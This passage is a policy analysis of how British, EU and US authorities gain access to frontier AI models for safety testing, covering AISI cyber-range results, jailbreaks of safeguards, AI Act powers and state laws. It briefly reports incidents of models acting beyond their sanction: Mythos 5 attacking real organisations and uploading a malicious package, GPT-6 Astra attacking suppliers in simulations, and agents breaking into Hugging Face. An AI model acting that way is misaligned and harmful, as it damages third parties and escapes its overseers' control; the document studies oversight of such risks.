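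Developers voluntarily gave the institute a good deal of access. Beaumont describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind and memoranda between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute. Microsoft joined in May 2026, according to AISI's list of publications. The list also includes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and, in July 2026, attacks on the systems AI companies use to monitor their own models.

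Beaumont thinks developers keep cooperating because the tests are rigorous and concern real risks. The tests are also useful to the companies. In 2025 the institute found dozens of weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse, and the companies could fix them without facing a penalty. Safeguards improved over the same period, but those of every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

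### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Cooperation was incomplete even in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March as an "experimental" model and took more than a month to publish a detailed account of its safety tests. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and the signatories included former defence secretary Des Browne.

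Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. But it also told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after the March release.

The parliamentarians had a stronger case about the late safety report than about government testing. At Seoul the companies promised to be open about risks, but none promised to let a government test every model before release. The episode also shows that a developer's nationality is only part of the problem, because Google DeepMind is based in London and had given the institute an earlier Gemini model before launch.

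### The main results of 2026

UK AISI's best-known results of 2026 are about hacking. It tested whether models could take over simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, from start to finish.

| Model and date of results | Result | Tested before release? | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Took over a small network in 3 of 10 runs | Early access; Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations | Not stated |
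| GPT-5.5, spring | Testers found a way past its safeguards in six hours | Apparently, but testers could not check the final safeguards | On |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | Took over the small network in 6 of 10 runs and a second network in 3 of 10 | Unclear; selected organisations already had an earlier version | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, December | Took over the hardest network in all 11 completed runs | Unclear | Off |
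| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Took over the hardest network in all 12 runs | Yes, from 10 to 13 November | Off |

*That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that UK AISI had early access to Mythos Preview. The institute's own account gives no testing dates. In the institute's test, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps needed to take over a network, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute had told Mythos Preview to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems. However, the model was still improving when it reached the limit on computation, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

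*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version a month later. The rise from three successes to six on the small network is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would give the newer one at least six of their nine successes in 20 runs nearly one time in five. The three successes on the second network are stronger evidence, because no model had completed it before.

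The institute ran into a limit of voluntary access with GPT-5.5. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, which would have given users access to the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. UK AISI's testers were the obvious people to check the fix, since they had found the jailbreak, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), they could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI had also used outside testers, though it had chosen them itself.

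### The hardest network

The institute spent five months building a much better protected network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weakness for models to find, but the builders planted none in this one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

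GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to take over the network, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of 12 successes in 12 attempts, though such a run does not prove that a model always succeeds. Henry de Zoete, who now leads the institute, wrote that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

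These figures do not show what a member of the public could do with the model. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is still alarming, because people sometimes get past safeguards and many real companies are less well protected than Zero Energy.

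OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in mid-November, and UK AISI said its own results supported that rating. The public learned of the UK AISI results about two weeks after the launch. The NCSC then told organisations to reassess their defences, advice that would have been more useful a month earlier.

The institute also has trouble keeping its tests hard enough. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, capabilities would roughly double in the time it took to build Zero Energy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded even that trend.

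### Testing without consent, and a test that went wrong

UK AISI does not need permission to test a model whose weights are public. In 2026 it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The government can use such tests to estimate how soon a dangerous ability will spread, but the testing happens too late to influence the model's release.

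Testers need a developer's consent to examine a closed model, and they have to earn it. In July 2026, during a routine cyber test with internet access and cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated the model's behaviour and described new security measures on 1 October, while acknowledging that work remained. A developer asked to supply its next model with safeguards off could reasonably want to see those measures first. A law could compel the developer to hand over the model without making the tests safer.

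### September 2026: American review first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving UK AISI access, although it had given American testers access, according to a Financial Times report relayed by ITPro. Anthropic had also released Claude 3 without British testing in March 2024, before it became one of the institute's closest partners. ITPro is therefore wrong to call the Mythos launch the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release.

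In its announcement, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to bring in more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". This suggests that Anthropic was not deciding alone who got access.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks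 OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to secure American systems before developers shared a model with partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, officials had applied it more loosely before, since UK AISI had spent time attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch.

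The security reason has some merit, because UK AISI often wants to test models with their safeguards off, and each additional organization that holds a model adds some risk of theft. But the institute belongs to a close ally and had shared its findings with American testers since 2024, and the US government would want to know about any flaw it found that affected American systems.

Even a request that American officials test first could, in practice, leave British testers no time before launch. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that finds flaws in hospital software, has a finished version on 25 January and plans to launch on 1 March. If American officials take 30 days, British testers get five. If the model is finished a week later, British testers get none unless the developer delays the launch for them.

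Stan reports that De Zoete publicly acknowledged the institute's lack of access to Anthropic's model. The institute continued testing other models. On 28 September it published results showing that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute therefore had some form of access to GPT-6 Astra, though possibly only after its release.

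### Whether access resumed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A Reuters report in the Straits Times said that President Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions about it.

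OpenAI's access arrangement resumed. On 10 November, a month after the reported reversal, the institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. But it had only four days to test the model on Zero Energy. The published accounts do not establish whether American officials had tested it first.

There is much less evidence about Anthropic, and it does not show whether the company has resumed giving Britain its models before release. UK AISI compared newer Claude models with Mythos 5 in its October investigation of the July incident, but it could have used versions that Anthropic had already released. AISI's December announcement of the Zero Energy results covers only OpenAI's models, though the institute expects to test other laboratories' models later.

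The September dispute exposed two weaknesses in voluntary access. A company can decline to share its next model, and another government can persuade it to decline. Anthropic had a particular reason to listen to the US government, which had forced its two best models off the market three months earlier. The British institute was skilled and had good relations with developers, but it still lost access, and a minister had to lobby the White House to restore it.

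### How far a British law could reach

Parliament can pass laws that bind foreign companies doing business in Britain. The Online Safety Act 2023, for example, covers foreign websites with many British users and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Parliament could similarly require any company that offers a frontier model in Britain to give UK AISI a copy or remote access some weeks beforehand.

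Enforcing such a law abroad is harder. When Ofcom, the regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under the Online Safety Act in 2025, the site's lawyer said it would not pay. Leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have far more to lose because they have offices in London and many British customers, so the threat of a large fine or of losing the British market would matter to them.

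But a law triggered by a British launch would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. Parliament could instead write a law that applied to any developer with staff or customers in Britain, wherever it released the model. That law would cover Mythos 5.1, but it might encourage developers to move staff elsewhere or keep their products out of Britain. Their leaving the British market would not remove the danger, because someone could still use Heron to attack a British hospital even if it were sold only in America.

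A British law would also have to work alongside American law. When the White House made a request in September, a developer with a legal duty to Britain could have answered that it had no choice, which is easier to tell an administration than that it prefers to cooperate with someone else. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic an order that covered foreigners, including British civil servants. Under such an order, obeying a British demand could have been an offence in the United States. A developer would probably have obeyed the American order, because its headquarters, most of its staff and its computers are in the United States.

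A British statute would therefore help most when a company is reluctant to give access or the American government has made only an informal request. It would help much less against an American order, which the administration has shown it can issue in an afternoon. An agreement between the two governments could address that problem directly. According to AISI, the partnership they signed in April 2024 already included sharing access to models, but it did not prevent the September request. A firmer agreement could set a period in which both institutes test a model at the same time.

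### British plans for legislation

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government planned to introduce the bill in 2025 but did not do so.

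The measures reported in October 2026 are narrower. According to Butcher, Narayan planned to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. The duty would fall on operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power networks, not AI developers. It would help the government learn about attacks after they happened, but would not give UK AISI a right to test the model that made them possible.

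Ministers have begun to speak more firmly. Narayan was due to warn that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards. Neither statement commits the government to compulsory testing. Common standards would ease the conflict with American law only if the United States accepted them, and President Trump prefers self-regulation.

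Supporters of compulsory access can point out that it would have let the institute see Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and check OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5. It would also treat developers equally. At present, a company that shares its model risks an embarrassing finding, which a competitor can avoid by declining to share.

The case against a legal right of access is based on how much companies already share voluntarily. It would be hard to write a statute requiring the openness OpenAI showed in the 2025 tests, and a company that feared a fine might have its lawyers answer every question. Staff who now tell testers where a filter is weak might leave them to find out for themselves. If a small country imposed legal duties on American companies, the White House might also respond by restricting access again.

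This is a good argument against making UK AISI a regulator that both helps companies fix weaknesses and punishes them for having them, but a weaker one against a minimum right of access. Britain separates these roles in aviation, where one body investigates accidents to learn from them and another enforces the safety rules. Parliament could require developers to supply the launch version and a safeguards-off model for a fixed period, and give any power to impose fines to a different body. Companies could still offer more. The law would also have to define "release". Otherwise, a developer could make an "experimental" model publicly available, as Google did in March 2025, and argue that the testing period had not begun.

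## 2024 to 2026: the EU's legal power to inspect models

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a legal right to examine frontier models. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties by demanding information, testing models and fining companies. Its AI Office does most of this work. By early December 2026 the office had sent developers formal questions, but no compulsory test of a model had become public.

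### Which models count

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This means a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to affect public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

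The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an approximation for "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training run. The formula multiplies by six because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

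Suppose Heron, the imaginary model that finds flaws in hospital software, has 250 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.5 × 10²⁵

Heron is over the threshold, which a model of its size would reach after training on about 6.7 trillion tokens. The developer can check the compute estimate against its hardware. Running 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% of that speed for 43 days also gives about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, and Heron would still be over the threshold if the true figure were 30% lower.

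A version with 150 billion parameters would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. But under the guidelines, the developer must count all the computation that adds to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the creation of private training data. If the developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the computation used for all 100. Another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations of fine-tuning and data generation would put the smaller model over the threshold.

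The threshold does not count computation used for safety tests or for training a larger "parent" model whose answers the developer uses to teach a smaller one. A small model could therefore learn a good deal from a very large one and stay under the threshold, although the Commission could still designate it.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the guidelines call for an estimate before the main training run begins. If Heron is due to launch in March, the Commission might hear about it the previous summer, much earlier than under the US order. The notification consists mainly of an estimate of computing power and an explanation of how the company calculated it, and does not include a copy of the model.

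The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, so Heron's filters would not exempt it.

### Duties without a permit

Article 55 gives developers of these models four further duties. They must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
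- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The company does all of this itself, so, as under President Biden's reporting duty, its documents reveal only what its own tests have found.

None of these duties requires the developer to wait for permission. Once it has notified the Commission and met its other obligations, it can launch Heron on 1 March even if nobody at the AI Office has looked at the model. The Commission would have to intervene to stop the launch.

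### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, companies should examine four risks in particular: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company should go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it has set in advance. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had a similar rule and also left this judgement to the company, but under the Code a regulator can question the criteria.

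The company also prepares a model report for the AI Office, due by the time the model goes on the European market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first supplies a shorter interim report. The AI Office could therefore receive the full report on Heron three weeks after the model's release.

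As well as testing the model itself, the company should have qualified independent evaluators test it. The Code allows two exceptions:

1. The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process.
2. The company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

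The first exception is sensible for a minor update, though the company itself makes the comparison. The second reflects a real shortage of outside evaluators, and the Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that the market for them was still developing. But a company could also qualify for the second exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. Even when outside evaluators take part, they are not government testers, and the company usually chooses them.

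Signing the Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta still has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. According to the guidelines, a company in this position may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it works. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. Only official European technical standards can do that, and the Code is meant to serve until they exist.

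### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's main powers are in Article 91, Article 92, Article 93 and Article 101.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Request the developer's required documents and anything else needed to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers |
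| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents member states. Either the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance, steps to reduce a risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate". For steps to reduce a risk, an evaluation must first have raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
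| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the company must get a chance to answer the preliminary findings |

A company that refuses a request under these powers can be fined. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

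When the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, it can evaluate a model without first exchanging letters with the company. It may hold a "structured dialogue" first, but the Act does not require one.

Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk, but not before it can ask for a recall, even though a recall is more drastic. A court would probably still expect good evidence that a recall was necessary.

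### The rules of July 2026

EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 with a package called the AI Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Christoph notes that this delay did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93, and the Commission's edition of the Act marks no Omnibus amendments in those articles. Enforcement therefore began on 2 August 2026 as planned, though developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

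A more important change came on 20 July 2026, when the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which explains how evaluations work. Article 92 mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The new rules add model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Testers can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, or more. On paper, this covers almost everything outside evaluators have asked for.

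The Commission can also make a company switch off logging of what the testers do, which would keep the developer from learning the test questions. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the test.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Before appointing one, it must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The model's developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

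The same regulation lets the Commission take urgent "interim measures", including ordering a developer to keep a model off the market. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. This is the closest the EU comes to a power to block a launch. The Commission could stop Heron if the developer had skipped its cyber tests, but it would find it harder to show a breach if the developer had done everything the Act required and had honestly missed the danger.

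### Inspection before launch

It is less clear whether the AI Office can demand a model before its developer offers it in Europe. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A developer could argue that an unreleased Heron is still a prototype and that the Commission therefore has no power to inspect it.

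The Commission takes a broader view. Its guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run, and mention requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle". The duty to notify would also make little sense if the Act did not cover models until launch. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission probably has the better argument where a developer has already notified it of a model and plans to launch it in Europe, and a weaker one where the developer intends to use the model only internally.

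### The first formal requests

During the first year, when the European Commission could not impose penalties, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Commission describes these dialogues as its first choice for assessing compliance. It planned to continue them after August and to use formal powers where they were not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed this to Euractiv but did not name the companies that received them. The requests went to leading developers and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de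 sécurité*).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named two recipients of information requests, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned two incidents from the summer, the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones.

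*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model, which might fall under the definition's exclusion for research and development. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the guidelines treat cyberattacks and the escape of a model's weights as reportable incidents.

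No public account describes an evaluation under Article 92, or a restriction, recall or fine under Articles 93 and 101. The AI Office may have tested a model in confidence, since it must protect trade secrets and need not announce every evaluation. The first condition for an evaluation is that information requested under Article 91 is insufficient, so finding voluntary documents insufficient does not by itself meet it. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's answers to an Article 91 request are also inadequate, the office can demand access to the model.

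### Access to Mythos and other new models

European officials have obtained access to the most powerful cyber models of 2026 by negotiation. In May, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic was under pressure to share Mythos. It also reports that Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

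Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that Anthropic made the offer in June, but the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure. Within days, the US order against foreign users took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* warns that such models help defenders only if defenders have reliable access to them. A European law cannot guarantee reliable access while the US government can cut off foreign users.

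ENISA received Mythos 5 in September and began testing it. Regnier said the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did. That was about five months after the first Mythos model was announced in April. By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get, Techzine reports.

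The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes the testing as voluntary and argues that it sets a very different precedent from a regulator using its own powers. That same week, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a badly configured test and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. The EU agency, ENISA, had been trying for months to examine Mythos and got access to this model only after the incident.

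ENISA's access is meant to help Europeans defend their networks, while an AI Office inspection checks whether a company has obeyed the law. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has itself tested Mythos 5.

### Models withheld from Europe

Most of a developer's duties under the Act depend on offering the model on the European market, so Anthropic could argue that the Commission had no right to examine Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations had it. A British law triggered by a launch would have the same limit.

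Mythos 5 shares an underlying model with Fable 5, and the Commission's guidelines treat everything a company builds from one main training run as the same model. If Anthropic offers Fable 5 to Europeans, the Commission could therefore argue that its powers already cover Mythos 5. Nobody appears to have tested this argument in court. In September the Commission would not tell reporters which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

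### Too few people, too late

In June, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. She said that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. UK AISI, which does not have to enforce a law, has more than 100 technical staff.

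The campaign group SaferAI counts only about 35 people working on enforcement and wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have only 110 people in total.

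The Commission can appoint outside experts from a standing list to help with testing, which is faster than hiring officials. In 2025 it invited bids worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. But the office needs its own specialists to decide what to test and to challenge a developer's account of the results. It has not publicly named an expert appointed for an evaluation under Article 92.

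Critics also say that the EU acts too late. Days before enforcement began, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence". Part of the delay was built into the law, because the Commission could not fine anyone for a breach between August 2025 and August 2026. Companies released models during that year, including Anthropic with the first version of Mythos.

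Regnier answered the criticism in September by saying that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", according to Cornelißen. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Commission officials otherwise defend a gradual approach. In the guidelines, they promise to be "collaborative, staged, and proportionate" and encourage companies to talk to the AI Office informally while still training a model.

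Informal contact can help if the office hears about a danger early enough for the company to fix it. Outsiders can't easily judge its effect, since the Commission publishes little about what companies changed as a result. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Her group and others urged the Commission to use its powers with confidence, although President Trump had threatened the EU over a €890 million fine on Google under a different law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November civil society groups were still calling for full enforcement.

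The Commission could show that its powers work without fining anyone. As a first step, it could test one recently released model and publish a short account of what access it asked for, whether the company provided it in time, and whether the tests found anything the company had missed. This would give other developers a much better idea of what to expect than another warning about recalls.

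## 2025 to 2026: American statutes, bills and the dispute over a legal duty

No American law gives federal officials a right to inspect frontier models comparable to the European Commission's. The binding rules come from three states. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois has also enacted a law. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Members of Congress have proposed going further, and people disagree about whether developers should have to submit their models for testing.

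### What California and New York require

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same general threshold as in President Biden's 2023 order. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, imposes its heavier duties only on "large" developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

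Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision; or escaping its developer's or user's control. An attack by Heron, the imaginary model that finds flaws in hospital software, might fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directed it, because the model would then have human supervision.

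Developers must publish a transparency report on each new model before or when they release it. Large developers must include a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that.

New York's legislature originally went further. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the New York bill as requiring companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after the legislature agreed to change it. In March 2026 she approved amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT.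 The amended text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not ban the release of dangerous models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Report on a new model | Before release or at the same time | Before release or at the same time |
| Report on a serious incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours |
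| Summary of risks from the company's internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

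New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The requirement resembles a permit, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

DWT points out that New York's regulator can write rules to implement the Act, a broad power that California's agency lacks. The regulator might use it to demand more detailed reports. A rule letting its staff test models would be harder to justify, because the Act gives the regulator no right to test them.

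Like President Biden's reporting duty, neither law would have revealed the danger in Heron, because the developer's own tests had missed it. Officials also might not have seen the company's report until launch day.

Both laws let the state's attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, as companies promised in Seoul, that commitment becomes legally binding. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just big enough to count as a large developer.

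The incident reports cover the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

### California's law after a year

In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while officials check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step but say California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information about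 serious incidents.

Checking is the law's weak point, because officials can question a company's documents but cannot run its model. The state has yet to settle basic matters, such as how detailed a framework should be and which incident reports deserve attention first. There is little public evidence of how well the law has worked. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised incident figures in 2027, and the state's technology department must advise by 1 January whether to change the definitions of who is covered. Singer and colleagues are well informed, but some have a stake in the outcome, as one contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

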